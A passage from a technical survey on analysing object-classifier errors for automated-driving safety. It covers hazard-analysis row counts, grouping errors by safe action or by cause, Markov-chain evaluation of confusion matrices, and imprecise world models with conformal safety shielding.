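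Two errors can be dangerous together even when each is harmless alone, so an analyst who examines each object separately can miss dangerous cases. Suppose the classifier reports phantom debris in the vehicle's lane and misses a cyclist in the next lane. If the phantom debris is the only error, the classifier detects the cyclist, and the vehicle stays in its lane and brakes gently. If the missed cyclist is the only error, the vehicle stays in its lane because nothing is reported ahead. If both errors occur, the vehicle steers around the reported debris and into the cyclist.

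Kemmann (2015), in *SAHARA*, found the same effect in an industrial analysis of an electric car with motors in its wheel hubs. A conventional analysis, which covered the loss of one vehicle function at a time, rated 8 of the 25 component failures too low, seven as QM and one as ASIL A. When Kemmann included combinations, all eight rose to ASIL D. One of the eight was a power failure that stopped the car from accelerating, removed the steering assistance and blocked the motors, which made the car unstable. A driver could cope with each problem alone but not with all three at once. Kemmann calculates that a car with 100 functions, each with one way to fail, has 2^100 combinations of failures, or about 10^30.

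### Row counts in published analyses

In *Towards Efficient Hazard Identification in the Concept Phase of Driverless Vehicle Development* (2020), Graubohm, Stolte and colleagues write the conventional list as the product of a set of malfunctions, M, and a set of scenes, S, which gives the analysis |M| × |S| rows. They consider it infeasible to combine every malfunction with every scenario for a complex automated vehicle.

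The largest published count is for a very simple vehicle. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* concerns a truck that follows a road-works vehicle along a motorway's hard shoulder, at no more than 10 km/h in its automated modes. The team combined 37 malfunctions with a set of scenes in each of four operating modes and obtained 21,312 events. After filtering, 1,462 were relevant, and experts judged 750 of these hazardous, 3.5% of the original list. The scenes were coarse, with road width, curvature and weather each classed only as "valid" or "invalid". A third value for each would have more than tripled the total. The team also considered only one malfunction at a time.

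Kemmann's analysis of a power steering system starts from 9 hazards, 14 locations and 15 manoeuvres, which make 1,890 combinations. The collection by Wu and colleagues has 3,000 rows from several industrial projects, all for one malfunction, unrequested drive force. These rows would fill at most 15% of a grid of nine factors with three values each.

Some tables are short. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (2026) covers driverless vehicles in a depot. It has eight hazards, two speed ranges, and two traffic situations that differ in whether people can walk freely among the vehicles, for at most 32 combinations. The vehicles stay below 25 mph on a closed site, so the analysts could leave out most of what varies on a public road.

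### Time and consistency

Each row takes time to complete because it requires several judgements. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2017) describes the malfunction and its consequences in each row, rates severity, exposure and controllability, and gives a rationale for each rating. It also gives a reason in each row where no hazard was found.

At ten minutes per case, one analyst would need 945 hours, or about 118 working days, for the 5,670 cases of the example. The two-object list would take 79,380 hours, or roughly 50 years. Ten minutes may be too low an estimate, since Kemmann reports that four experts spent about two weeks checking exposure ratings for consistency in a set of 148 situations. Even if two weeks was their combined working time, the check alone took about half an hour per situation.

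The experts still missed errors. Kemmann's program compared pairs of situations in which one was a special case of the other. Driving on a motorway in rain, for example, cannot be more common than driving on a motorway, so its exposure rating must not be higher. The program took about five minutes to find 19 ratings that broke this rule and 14 duplicate situations. It could not check most of the list, because only 60 of the 148 situations were related to another in this way.

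Analysts also disagree with each other. Wu and colleagues had two functional-safety engineers independently review each row after training on the same definitions and borderline cases. The engineers agreed on about 90% of their annotations, and a senior engineer settled the rest. If reviewers disagreed about one in ten rows in the example, a third person would have to settle 567 rows.

Splitting a situation into many table rows can also make its risk look smaller. In the exposure scale Kemmann reproduces from ISO 26262, a situation that takes up more than 10% of operating time is E4, 1% to 10% is E3, and less than 1% is E2. Suppose a vehicle spends 12% of its time on main roads with pedestrians nearby, and failing to brake there is rated S3 and C3. As one row, the failure is E4 and requires ASIL D. If the team splits the row by speed, distance and visibility, it gets 27 rows with an average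 of 0.4% each. Rows of that size are E2 and require only ASIL B, although the vehicle is no less dangerous. ISO 26262 tells analysts to make sure that the level of detail does not lower the ASIL inappropriately, but a team with thousands of rows may not notice when this happens.

Language models could save some of this time. *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety Analysis with Generative AI* (Abbaspour, Arab and Mousavi, 2024) reports faster analysis and wider coverage when engineers used generative AI. However, the models' ratings are still unreliable. Wu and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, and scored their ASIL ratings by macro-F1, which gives rare levels as much weight as common ones and has a maximum of 1. The best score was 0.261. Across the nine models, 14.9% of the rows that engineers had rated ASIL A, B or C received a QM rating. That share rose to 41.0% when the prompt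 asked for written reasoning first. A team that reviewed only the rows rated above QM would miss these errors.

### Too few test examples per cell

A detailed table also needs an error rate for each row, and dividing the test data among many rows leaves few examples in each. The earlier test of 2,000 pedestrians produced four reports of "debris". If those pedestrians are spread evenly over 81 situations, each situation has about 25. The four errors can fall in at most four situations, so at least 77 have no errors. Those situations' error rates remain uncertain, because a classifier that makes no such error on 25 pedestrians could still, at 95% confidence, have a true error rate of 11%.

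A team needs about 3,000 examples without an error to show at the same confidence that a rate is below 0.1%. Six leaf classes in 81 situations make 486 combinations, which would require almost 1.5 million labelled objects. The Cityscapes training and validation images contain about 65,000 humans and vehicles, and most of these images are for training.

Real data also cover the situations unevenly. Cordts and colleagues recorded in cities and deliberately avoided heavy rain and snow, and *A Survey on Instance Segmentation* describes the images as taken by day in good weather. In the example, only the "clear" visibility value would have much data, and the motorway situations would have little or none. At most 18 of the 81 situations would be well covered.

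Collecting more data at random is a slow way to cover rare situations. If one pedestrian in 10,000 appears in a particular situation, a team would have to record about 30 million pedestrians to find 3,000 in that situation. In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) consider it infeasible to test on datasets that cover all possible real-world situations. They propose adding test data that is likely to expose defects, and they expect measured performance to fall at first if the added data does so. Such a test set finds errors with fewer images, but its error rate no longer estimates the rate on the road, because the team has deliberately chosen difficult images.

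## Grouping errors by the action they lead to and by their cause

The 5,670 cases in the six-class example contain a lot of repetition. A planner may pass a cone exactly as it passes debris, so confusing the two does not change its action. A single gap in the training data may also cause hundreds of errors. Analysts can therefore group errors by the action they lead to or by their cause, and examine each group once.

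### When an error leaves the safe actions unchanged

Czarnecki gives a condition for ignoring an error altogether. He writes Safe(s) for the set of actions that are safe in state s. The sets come from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a collection of formal driving rules on matters such as following distance, right of way and caution where visibility is limited. RSS assumes perfect perception. If perception reports s′ when the true state is s, the error is irrelevant to safety as long as

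Safe(s) = Safe(s′).

The planner treats s′ as the true state and chooses an action from Safe(s′). If Safe(s′) equals the set of actions that are safe in the true state, any action the planner chooses is safe.

Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 50 km/h towards an object at the kerb 40 m ahead, and the planner can hold its speed, slow down and leave a wide gap, or stop. All three actions are safe if the object is debris, but only the last two are safe if it is a pedestrian who may step out. If the classifier reports a pedestrian as debris, the planner may hold its speed, which could injure the pedestrian. The opposite error removes a safe option from the planner and makes the vehicle arrive a little later.

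The rule's result depends on how finely the analyst describes the actions. With half a second of reaction time, the vehicle must brake at 2.9 m/s² or more to stop within 40 m. If perception places the pedestrian at 41 m, 2.8 m/s² seems to be enough. When each braking rate is a separate action, the sets of safe actions differ, and almost every small error in distance would count as relevant. With only three broad actions, the sets are the same and the error doesn't count. Broad actions shorten the list of errors, but they can hide one that leaves the vehicle a metre short of the room it needs.

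The condition also applies to one moment at a time. At 100 m, holding speed may be safe whether the object is a pedestrian or debris, so confusing the two does not matter at that distance. The same confusion is dangerous if it lasts until the vehicle is 30 m away. An analyst can drop the distant case only if the nearer one stays in the analysis.

### Sixteen groups instead of seventy errors

Errors that are relevant can still share a row if they change the safe set in the same way, meaning that they have the same Safe(s) and the same Safe(s′). In the six-class example, assume that all classes under one superclass call for the same actions. The true state can then be a vulnerable road user, a vehicle, a static object or an empty road, and the report can be any of the three superclasses, "something" or "nothing". The table shows how many of the 70 errors fall into each combination:

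| True state | Reported as vulnerable road user | Reported as vehicle | Reported as static object | Reported as "something" | Reported as "nothing" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vulnerable road user | 4 (dropped) | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| vehicle | 6 | 4 (dropped) | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| static object | 6 | 6 | 4 (dropped) | 2 | 2 |
| empty road | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | correct |

Twelve errors stay within one superclass and drop out of the analysis: six confusions between neighbouring leaf classes, such as car and truck, and six under-classifications, in which the classifier reports the direct superclass. The other 58 fall into 16 groups. With 81 situations, this leaves 1,296 cases instead of 5,670. At ten minutes per case, one analyst could finish in 27 working days instead of 118.

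Reporting a pedestrian as debris now shares a row with five other errors. In all six, the classifier reports a pedestrian or a cyclist as a cone, debris or a static object, so the planner treats someone who may move as stationary. This new row is much narrower than the HAZOP row "incorrect", which also included trucks reported as cars. The team should still rate the new row by its most severe error, because the same wrong manoeuvre may injure one person more seriously than another.

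Grouping also halves the amount of test data needed. Three superclasses in 81 situations make 243 combinations. At 3,000 examples each, these require 729,000 labelled objects instead of almost 1.5 million. However, the combined error rate depends on the mix of classes in the test set, so a team that tested mostly pedestrians could miss a high error rate for cyclists.

### When neighbouring classes need different actions

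The reduction to 16 groups fails wherever two classes under one superclass need different actions. Suppose a cyclist is riding towards the road on a side path at 20 km/h and is 12 m from the vehicle's lane. The vehicle is travelling at 50 km/h and is 40 m from the point where their paths cross, so it will arrive in 2.9 seconds. The cyclist will be in the lane from about 2.2 to 3.1 seconds from now. If the classifier reports a pedestrian and the planner assumes a walking speed of 5 km/h, the planner will calculate that the person needs more than eight seconds to reach the lane, and the vehicle will hold its speed and hit the cyclist.

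The reverse error can also cause harm. In the earlier FMEA table, the classifier reports a pedestrian as a cyclist, and the vehicle brakes too late to avoid injuring the pedestrian. Grouping by superclass would have removed that row from the analysis, even though it tied for the highest risk priority number.

Static objects can also require different actions. A row of cones may close a lane because people are working in it, whereas debris does not mean that a lane is closed. If the perception system mistakes the first cone for debris, the planner may steer around it and return to the closed lane.

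Before dropping the twelve errors, an analyst therefore has to check each pair of neighbouring classes in each situation. If pedestrians and cyclists need different actions, there are five kinds of true state and seven kinds of report, which make 5 × 6 = 30 groups. Across all 81 situations, this gives 2,430 cases. If the difference matters in only 27 situations, the total is 1,674, still less than a third of the original list.

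Whether a difference matters depends on the planner. A planner that predicts movement from measured speed would use the cyclist's 20 km/h approach, whatever class the cyclist was assigned, and might brake in time. Another might use the class to predict whether the person will stop at the kerb.

### Replacing class labels with what the planner needs to know

A confusion matrix has a separate entry for each kind of misclassification, even when several kinds lead to the same action. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, calculate how these errors affect a car over its whole approach to a pedestrian. In their model, the car drives along a road divided into 65 cells. The pavement beside cell 57 has a pedestrian, another object or nothing on it. The car must stop at cell 56 if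 there is a pedestrian, must not stop there otherwise, and must never stop at an earlier cell.

In each time step, the classifier reports one of the three labels, and the controller treats it as the truth. The controller prepares to stop for a pedestrian, slows to one cell per step for another object and accelerates if the pavement appears empty. The car's speed can change by only one cell per step. For a true class x, the probability of moving from one state of the car, s₁, to another, s₂, is

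Pr(s₁ → s₂) = sum of C(y, x) over all labels y that lead from s₁ to s₂,

where C(y, x) is the probability that the classifier reports y when the true class is x. The sum groups errors by action, since it combines all labels that produce the same movement. Together, the probabilities define a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one. Badithela and colleagues use an existing program, Storm, to calculate the probability that the car meets its requirements.

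In one of their examples, the classifier reports a pedestrian correctly with probability 10/15, as another object with probability 2/15 and as an empty pavement with probability 3/15. The car starts at a speed of ten and has barely enough room to stop, so it must slow down in every step. For the first nine steps, the label "object" has the same effect as "pedestrian". Only in the last step must the label be correct. The probability of stopping is therefore

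(12/15)⁹ × 10/15 ≈ 0.09.

The paper prints 0.895, ten times the correct value. If every wrong label counted as a failure, the estimated chance of success would be (10/15)¹⁰, or less than 0.02. Taking the controller's actions into account makes that estimate about five times as high for the same classifier.

The estimate also depends on the classifier's errors being independent from one step to the next. In real video, a figure that looks like debris in one image will probably look like debris in the next. If the classifier gave the same label throughout the approach, the car in this example would stop with probability 10/15, or 67%, instead of 9%. At lower speeds, lasting errors would make the result worse, because in the model a slow car can recover from a wrong label as soon as a correct one follows.

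Badithela and colleagues also examine the common advice to maximise recall for pedestrians. Recall is the share of real pedestrians that the classifier reports as pedestrians, while precision is the share of reported pedestrians that are real. Raising one usually lowers the other. By the study's formula, a classifier with a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.7 would report a pedestrian in about 19% of time steps without one. With a recall of 0.7 and a precision of 0.9, the figure would be about 4%. Higher recall made the car more likely to stop for a pedestrian, but also to stop unnecessarily.

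Badithela and colleagues conclude that maximising recall is not always the best way to meet the requirements. This result is limited because their requirements treat a needless stop as a failure, just like driving past a waiting pedestrian. Needless stops can cause rear-end collisions, but most would probably do less harm than hitting a pedestrian. A team that gave needless stops less weight might still prefer high recall.

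*Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, a California Institute of Technology thesis chapter adapted partly from this paper, replaces the class labels with combinations of propositions such as "there is a pedestrian" and "there is an obstacle". With these two propositions, the true state and the report can each be "neither", "pedestrian only", "obstacle only" or "both". The labels do not count pedestrians, because a planner that stops for any group of them takes the same action for three as for four.

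These labels can greatly reduce the number of possible errors when several objects are present. In the six-class example, there were 456,190 possible joint errors with three objects. If the planner needs to know only which of the three superclasses are present, there are 2³ = 8 possible states and 8 × 7 = 56 errors, however many objects there are. The number rises if the planner needs this information for separate parts of the road. With two lanes, there are 8² = 64 states and 64 × 63 = 4,032 errors.

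The thesis chapter applies the method to nuScenes, a dataset of real street scenes, using PointPillars, a detector that works on laser data. The chapter counts all humans as pedestrians and all vehicles and other objects as obstacles. The table below, calculated from the chapter's counts, compares three ways of scoring the same detections. The last two columns cover only areas with pedestrians and no obstacles, where a report is correct if it is exactly "pedestrian only".

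| Distance from the vehicle | Individual pedestrians detected as pedestrians | Correct reports for a whole distance band | Correct reports for patches about as wide as a car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 m | 64% | 72% | 65% |
| 11–20 m | 66% | 74% | 65% |
| 21–30 m | 62% | 65% | 62% |
| 31–40 m | 60% | 60% | 59% |

The detector appears best when scored by whole distance bands because each band is a ring around the vehicle. If it finds a pedestrian behind the vehicle but misses one in front in the same ring, its report that the ring contains a pedestrian still counts as correct, even though planning depends on detecting the one in front. Dividing the ring into patches about 2.5 m wide removes most of this false credit.

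The choice of labels also affects the calculated safety of the car. For a pedestrian at the crossing, scoring by whole distance bands gave the highest probability of meeting the requirements, followed by patches and then individual objects. According to the chapter, scoring by individual objects may be too cautious and scoring by whole bands too lenient. All the probabilities were far below the 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁹ that people often expect of such systems, partly because the study used only one sensor and did not track objects between images.

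The method can also turn a requirement on the car into one on the detector, which a developer can test directly. In the chapter's example, the car must meet its pedestrian requirement with a probability of at least 0.99 × (1 − 0.1d), where the distance d is between 1 and 10 units. The detector must then recognise at least a fraction 1.02 − 0.063d of pedestrians, and never less than 60%. That is about 96% at a distance of 1 and 70% at a distance of 5.

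### Deriving classes from traffic law

An analyst can also start from what the law requires a vehicle to do, rather than from a planner. *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving* (Mori, Brown and Peters, 2023) derives classes from the German road traffic regulations. It first lists every requirement on a car's behaviour and the objects each requirement concerns. For example, the rule that vehicles must let pedestrians cross at a pedestrian crossing creates a duty towards pedestrians, and it also means that the vehicle must be able to recognise the carriageway.

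Objects with the same set of requirements become one class, because there is no legal reason to distinguish them. Mori and colleagues arrange the classes in a tree, starting with objects that have no requirements and placing each other class below one that has only some of its requirements. If a class has several possible parents, they compare the penalties for breaking the rules that each parent lacks and choose the parent for which the most severe of these penalties is highest.

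Next, they split some classes according to how likely and how serious a collision would be. This separates vulnerable road users from other traffic, harmful obstacles from less harmful ones, and objects that may move erratically, such as animals, from the rest. Finally, they add familiar categories from the legal text and existing datasets. For example, trees and walls may require the same behaviour, but they look so different that human labellers and classifiers may need separate names for them.

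The results section describes 39 legal classes, six additional safety classes and 80 perceptual categories, which are based on appearance. The discussion instead gives totals of 49 legal and safety classes and 100 perceptual categories, and the paper does not explain the difference. With the lower figures, the perceptual categories have 80 × 79 = 6,320 possible confusions, while the legal and safety classes have 45 × 44 = 1,980. Grouping by required behaviour rather than appearance would therefore remove more than two-thirds of the possible confusions.

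Mori and colleagues find limited agreement between their classes and those of two common datasets, nuScenes (23 detection classes) and Mapillary Vistas (66 classes). Both datasets have fewer classes than their tree, even though the tree leaves out the different kinds of traffic signs, of which there may be 313 or more. About half of the legal classes concern things a vehicle cannot collide with, such as types of location, and a detector that draws boxes around objects cannot report many of these.

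Few of the remaining confusions were harmless. Mori and colleagues looked for less specific legal classes that could serve as cautious substitutes for more specific ones. They found four candidates and rejected two, because mistaking a motorway or a built-up area for something else leads to a serious misjudgement of the permitted speed. They conclude that most errors between legal classes lead directly to a breach of the rules. The three superclasses of the running example are very coarse compared with their tree. We would need strong evidence to assume that each superclass needs only one kind of action on a real road.

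A tree based on law does not depend on a particular planner, so it stays valid when developers change the software. However, it may not fit another country, and Mori and colleagues have applied their method to only one legal text. They also leave out properties that change over time, such as the colour of a traffic light. A classifier could therefore put every object in the right class and still report a red light as green.

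### Grouping observed errors by their cause

Grouping by action does not explain why a classifier makes an error. To find out, engineers traditionally look through the misclassified images one by one, which takes too long when there are hundreds or thousands. Clustering algorithms group these images by computed similarity, and an engineer then examines a few from each group. If all the images in one cluster show people crouching at night, the likely cause is a lack of such images in the training data.

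Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2022), in *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction*, describe two such methods. The older one, HUDD (Heatmap-based Unsupervised Debugging of DNNs), has seven steps:

1. For each misclassified image, the program calculates heatmaps that show how much each neuron in a layer contributed to the output. It measures the distance between the heatmaps of every pair of images and clusters the images accordingly.
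2. Engineers inspect a few images per cluster and describe the unsafe condition they have in common.
3. Engineers collect new, unlabelled images.
4. The program selects the new images that resemble one of the clusters.
5. Engineers label the selected images.
6. The program duplicates some of them so that each cause has enough examples.
7. The program retrains the classifier on the old and new images together.

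HUDD needs access to the network's internals, which a carmaker may not have if it buys the classifier from a supplier. Attaoui and colleagues therefore developed SAFE (Safety Analysis based on Feature Extraction), which needs only the images. SAFE shrinks each misclassified image to 224 × 224 pixels and describes it with 512 numbers using VGG-16, a separate network already trained to recognise everyday objects. It then reduces these to 256 with principal component analysis, a standard statistical method.

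The clustering algorithm, DBSCAN, finds dense regions among the resulting points. Its settings are a distance ε and a minimum number of points, MinPts. A point with at least MinPts others within the distance ε is a core point, and nearby core points form a cluster together with their neighbours. DBSCAN treats all other points as noise. SAFE sets ε by sorting the distances between each point and its nearest neighbour and finding where they begin to rise sharply. It then tries several values of MinPts and keeps the one that gives the best-separated clusters.

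Attaoui and colleagues demonstrate SAFE on a network that classifies the direction of a driver's head into nine classes. SAFE sorted 1,580 misclassified images into 20 clusters. In some clusters, one eye was hidden because the head was turned. In others, the head's direction was close to the border between two classes, and the training set had too few such images. A similar analysis of a network that classifies the direction of a driver's gaze produced a cluster of eyes looking straight ahead, a direction for which the developers had not defined a class. More training data would not have corrected this error without a new class.

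Inspecting about five images per cluster, as suggested, cuts the number of images to look at from 1,580 to 100, a reduction of 94%. The actual reduction is uncertain because the paper's figures conflict. The reported accuracy of 88.03% on 2,825 test images would mean only about 338 errors, in which case the reduction would be 70%.

Clustering can also reduce labelling work. In the same example, the engineers supplied 4,103 new images and SAFE selected 154 for retraining, fewer than 4%. Attaoui and colleagues report that, across six networks, retraining with SAFE improved on the original models by up to 35% and gave better results overall than the alternatives, including HUDD.

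### Mixed clusters and discarded errors

The savings are worthwhile only if the images in a cluster really have the same cause. A cluster's purity is the share of its images that belong to its main cause. Suppose 90 of the 100 images in a cluster show crouching pedestrians, and the other ten were taken through a wet camera lens. An engineer who looks at five images chosen at random has a 58% chance of seeing none of those ten. The engineer would then record one cause and overlook the other.

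To calculate purity, someone must already know the cause of each error, and Attaoui and colleagues point out that this information is usually missing. They use the silhouette index instead. For each image, let a be its average distance to the other images in its cluster and b its average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. The index is

(b − a) / max(a, b).

A value near 1 means that the image fits its cluster well. However, the index measures similarity, and errors on similar images can have different causes. SAFE is especially prone to this problem because it describes images with a network other than the one that made the errors. HUDD's heatmaps at least show what influenced the wrong output.

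A common feature may also be a coincidence. If most images in a cluster show a wet road, but so do most correctly classified images in the test set, the wet road does not by itself show that rain caused the errors. Engineers need to compare the errors with correct results before they accept an explanation.

Clustering may discard rare errors as noise, so the engineer never sees them. Attaoui and colleagues describe ten images in which the eye is in an unusual position. These images form a cluster if MinPts is 10 or lower, but become noise if it is higher. Attaoui and colleagues consider this unlikely because their procedure normally chooses a value no higher than 10. In the head-direction example, it chose 9.

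Clustering groups errors by similarity and frequency and does not account for harm. In the test of 2,000 pedestrians, the 60 reported as cyclists could easily form a cluster, but the most dangerous confusion, reporting a pedestrian as debris, occurred only four times. Even with a minimum cluster size of 9, those four errors would either join a cluster of other errors or become noise.

Recent research still uses clustering, including to score tests. *CAFD* (2026), a study of methods for finding faults in neural networks, counts clusters as well as failed images, because one fault can make many images fail. A test that produces 100 failures from two causes is less informative than one that produces 20 failures from ten. The study uses a clustering method by Aghababaeyan and colleagues, who chose its settings with two statistical measures and then examined the final clusters by hand. According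 to *CAFD*, they found that the errors in each cluster shared a cause that differed from those of the other clusters. This supports the approach, but it relies on people's judgement of what the images had in common.

### Changes to the planner and errors not yet seen

An analyst can group errors by action before anyone has trained a classifier, because the grouping requires only the class hierarchy and the planner's responses. The groups therefore also include errors that nobody has yet observed. But they are valid only for that planner. Suppose the planner passes cones and debris in the same way, so the analyst drops confusions between them from the analysis. If developers later change the planner to treat cones as the edge of a closed lane, confusing the two can send the vehicle into the roadworks. The analyst then has to recheck every group that involves static objects, even though the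 classifier has not changed.

*Evaluation Metrics for Object Detection for Autonomous Systems* (2023), which uses the same kinds of confusion matrix as the thesis chapter, reports that the best choice of classifier also depends significantly on the design of planning and control. A supplier who sells one classifier to two carmakers with different planning and control designs therefore cannot give both the same list of harmless errors.

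Part of the repeated work can be automated. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) describes evaluations that run the planner once with the detected objects and once with the true objects, then compare the results. After a software update, a team could run this comparison overnight on its recorded data. If the planner chooses the same action both times, the error made no difference in that recording. This does not prove that the two safe sets are equal, because the planner might choose differently if another vehicle were nearby.

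Other measures do not use the planner. The same study proposes one based on simple geometric constraints on the boxes around detected objects, and checks it against collision rates in simulation. *EPSM* (2025) combines a risk score for object detection errors with one for lane detection errors. On DeepAccident, a dataset for studying accidents, it identified dangerous errors that precision, recall and similar measures did not capture. These measures are easier to reuse, but they cannot show that a particular planner will handle two labels in the same way.

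Clusters of error images describe the classifier, so they remain valid when the planner changes but become outdated when developers retrain the classifier. They also contain only errors that occurred in the test. If the test set has no children in animal costumes, there can be no cluster for them, however often the classifier would mistake them for animals. SAFE has the same limitation when it selects new images for retraining, because it selects those that resemble known errors and misses those the classifier would get wrong for other reasons.

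A team can group errors first by action and then by cause. In the test of 2,000 pedestrians, the classifier made 120 errors. If pedestrians and cyclists need the same action in the situations tested, the team can set aside the 60 pedestrians reported as cyclists and the 36 reported as vulnerable road users. That leaves 20 missed pedestrians and four reported as debris, few enough for an engineer to look at every image without clustering. In a larger test with thousands of dangerous errors, the team could cluster the images within each action group and separately examine any that DBSCAN marks as noise. An engineer would then still see the pedestrians reported as debris, even if no other errors looked like them.

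## Analysing errors at a higher level of the class hierarchy

Grouping errors by action works only if every class in a group has the same safe actions. Pedestrians and cyclists do not have the same safe actions when a cyclist is riding towards the road. An analyst can still treat them as one class, "vulnerable road user", if at least one action is safe for both and the planner always chooses such an action. Replacing a detailed description with a coarser one in this way is called abstraction, and it lets a single result cover many cases.

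### When a result for a superclass is valid

Abstraction is sound if a result for a superclass holds for every class under it. An average is not enough. If a vehicle can safely drive over 99% of the static objects on a road, the statement "static objects are safe to drive over" is still false. For a superclass C with leaf classes c₁, c₂ and so on, the safe actions are

Safe(C) = Safe(c₁) ∩ Safe(c₂) ∩ …,

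where ∩ keeps only the actions that appear in every set.

In the earlier side-path example, the vehicle hit a cyclist whom the classifier had reported as a pedestrian. If the classifier had reported "vulnerable road user", the planner would have had to choose an action that was safe for both cyclists and pedestrians, and the vehicle would have braked. It would also have braked unnecessarily for a real pedestrian.

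Every real object must also belong somewhere in the hierarchy. If the root class, "something", includes only the six leaf classes, a result for "something" does not cover a horse. Developers can avoid this problem by defining the root by physical properties, for example as any solid body more than 10 cm high.

The 81 situations are abstractions too. "Medium speed, middle distance" covers every speed from 30 to 70 km/h and every distance from 20 to 60 m. The rating in the earlier FMEA table was for a single point in this range, 50 km/h and 40 m, where the vehicle can stop by braking at 2.9 m/s². At 70 km/h and 20 m, it would have to brake at 18 m/s², about twice what is possible with tyres on a dry road. A result for the middle of the range is therefore not sound for the whole range. The analyst has to rate the worst combination of speed and distance or divide the range into smaller parts.

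### Imprecise world models

*PURSS* (Perceptual Uncertainty Aware Responsibility Sensitive Safety; Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2020) extends the driving rules of RSS, which assume perfect perception, to uncertain perception. Perception outputs an imprecise world model, which covers a set of states that could be true, instead of a single state. Czarnecki calls making a value less precise "lifting", and gives a rule for lifting each kind of value. The examples in the table assume that the vehicle is travelling at 48 to 52 km/h.

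| Precise value | Lifted value | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Class | Superclass | "pedestrian" becomes "vulnerable road user" |
| Continuous value | Interval | 40 m becomes 38 to 42 m |
| Discrete value | Set of values | "standing" becomes "standing or walking" |
| Derived value | Result of set operations or interval arithmetic | time to reach the object becomes 2.6 to 3.2 s |

An action is safe in the imprecise model only if it is safe in every precise state that the model covers. If the model places the pedestrian 38 to 42 m away, the planner must brake as if the distance were 38 m, which requires a deceleration of 3.1 m/s² at 50 km/h. If the true distance is 40 m, the vehicle stops farther from the pedestrian than necessary.

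If the reported set contains the true state, any action the planner may choose is safe in that state, so the analyst need not examine the report further. In the six-class example, the analyst can skip all twelve under-classifications, which account for 972 of the 5,670 cases. The other 58 errors still need analysis because their reported sets exclude the true state. For example, a planner that receives "vehicle" for a pedestrian will look for an action that is safe for cars and trucks, which may not be safe for the pedestrian.

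The set therefore has to be large enough, and Salay and Czarnecki (2022) show how to choose it in *A Safety Assurable Human-Inspired Perception Architecture*. For example, a classifier might give a photograph of a person walking beside a bicycle the probabilities cyclist 0.55, pedestrian 0.40 and car 0.05. The most probable class, cyclist, would be wrong. Cyclist and pedestrian have a total probability of 0.95, so they form the 95% credible set, which is the smallest set whose total probability is at least 95%. An action that is safe for both classes will be safe at least 95% of the time.

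In the six-class tree, these two classes make up "vulnerable road user". At 99%, the set would also have to include "car", and the lowest superclass that covers all three is "something".

The guarantee depends on calibration, meaning that about 95% of the objects given a probability of 0.95 belong to the class. Calibration is harder to check at higher probabilities because the errors that would reveal miscalibration are rarer.

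### The lane-obstruction example

Czarnecki applies the method to the lane ahead, using a small tree. The root, "any", divides into "no lane obstruction" and "lane obstruction". An obstruction is either static or a vehicle in front. The planner can continue, stop or follow, and perception has to meet a different requirement at each level:

| Distinction | Parameter α | Required accuracy | Share of driving time |
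|---|---|---|---|
| Obstruction or none | 10⁻⁹ | distance within 5 cm | 100% |
| Static obstruction or vehicle in front | 10⁻⁴ | distance within 25 cm, speed within 0.5 m/s | 90% |

Czarnecki calls α a confidence level, but a set with only a 10⁻⁹ probability of containing the true state would be useless. The values make sense if α is the permitted probability that the true state lies outside the reported set. Salay and Czarnecki summarise the same method but use α for the probability that the true state lies inside the set, so 10⁻⁹ would become 0.999999999 in their notation.

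Czarnecki also gives no unit for α. At ten images a second, one error in 10⁹ images is one error in about 28,000 hours of driving. An allowance of 10⁻⁹ errors per hour would be 36,000 times stricter. A team that adopts these figures has to choose a unit before it can test anything.

Dividing the analysis into two levels greatly reduces the evidence needed, because only the decision whether the lane is blocked has to meet the 10⁻⁹ limit. Showing at 95% confidence that an error rate is below 10⁻⁹ takes about 3 billion trials without an error, while 30,000 are enough for 10⁻⁴.

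However, the planner must not rely on the finer distinction where an error could cause a crash. The RSS following distance is the distance covered during the reaction time, plus the vehicle's own braking distance, minus the braking distance of the vehicle in front. At 50 km/h, with half a second of reaction time and both vehicles braking at 6 m/s², the vehicle needs a gap of 7 m behind one moving at the same speed and 23 m behind a stationary one. For high-integrity decisions, the planner therefore uses only "lane obstruction" and acts conservatively, in this case by keeping enough room to stop.

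A learned classifier is unlikely to meet the stricter requirement. In the same presentation, Czarnecki concludes that developers cannot currently assure machine learning to the level needed for collision avoidance. He sees a use for it in reducing risk further ahead, and wants developers to assess uncertainty for all sensors combined and over time. A laser scanner may detect that a solid body is in the lane without recognising what it is.

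### When no action is safe for every state

Sometimes the safe sets have no action in common, as Salay and Czarnecki acknowledge. Suppose a vehicle is too close to a side path to stop before it, and someone is approaching on the path. If the person is a cyclist, braking lets them cross in front. If the person is a slower pedestrian, the vehicle has to hold its speed and clear the path first, because braking would put it there just as the pedestrian arrives. If the perception system reports only "vulnerable road user", the planner has no action that is safe in both cases.

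Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, study this problem with an experimental system that guides aircraft along taxiways using camera images. The system can go left, right or straight on, and a "shield" removes unsafe actions in three steps:

1. For each precise state and action, a program calculates the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. It allows the action if this is at most a chosen limit λ.
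2. A method called conformal prediction uses labelled images that were not part of the training data to decide how many candidate states perception must report. The true state is then in the set with a probability of at least 1 − α.
3. The shield allows an action only if step 1 allows it for every state in the set.

In the case study, the system was less likely to reach unsafe states with this shield than with shields built for perfect perception. The drawback is what Scarbro and colleagues call stuck states, in which the shield allows no action. They suggest ending autonomous operation in these states and measuring before deployment how often this would happen. An aircraft crew can take over on a taxiway, but a driverless car needs its own fallback, such as approaching side paths more slowly.

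A small λ can also add up to a large risk. With perfect perception, a safe start and no stuck states, Scarbro and colleagues prove that the probability of reaching an unsafe state within n steps is at most

1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ.

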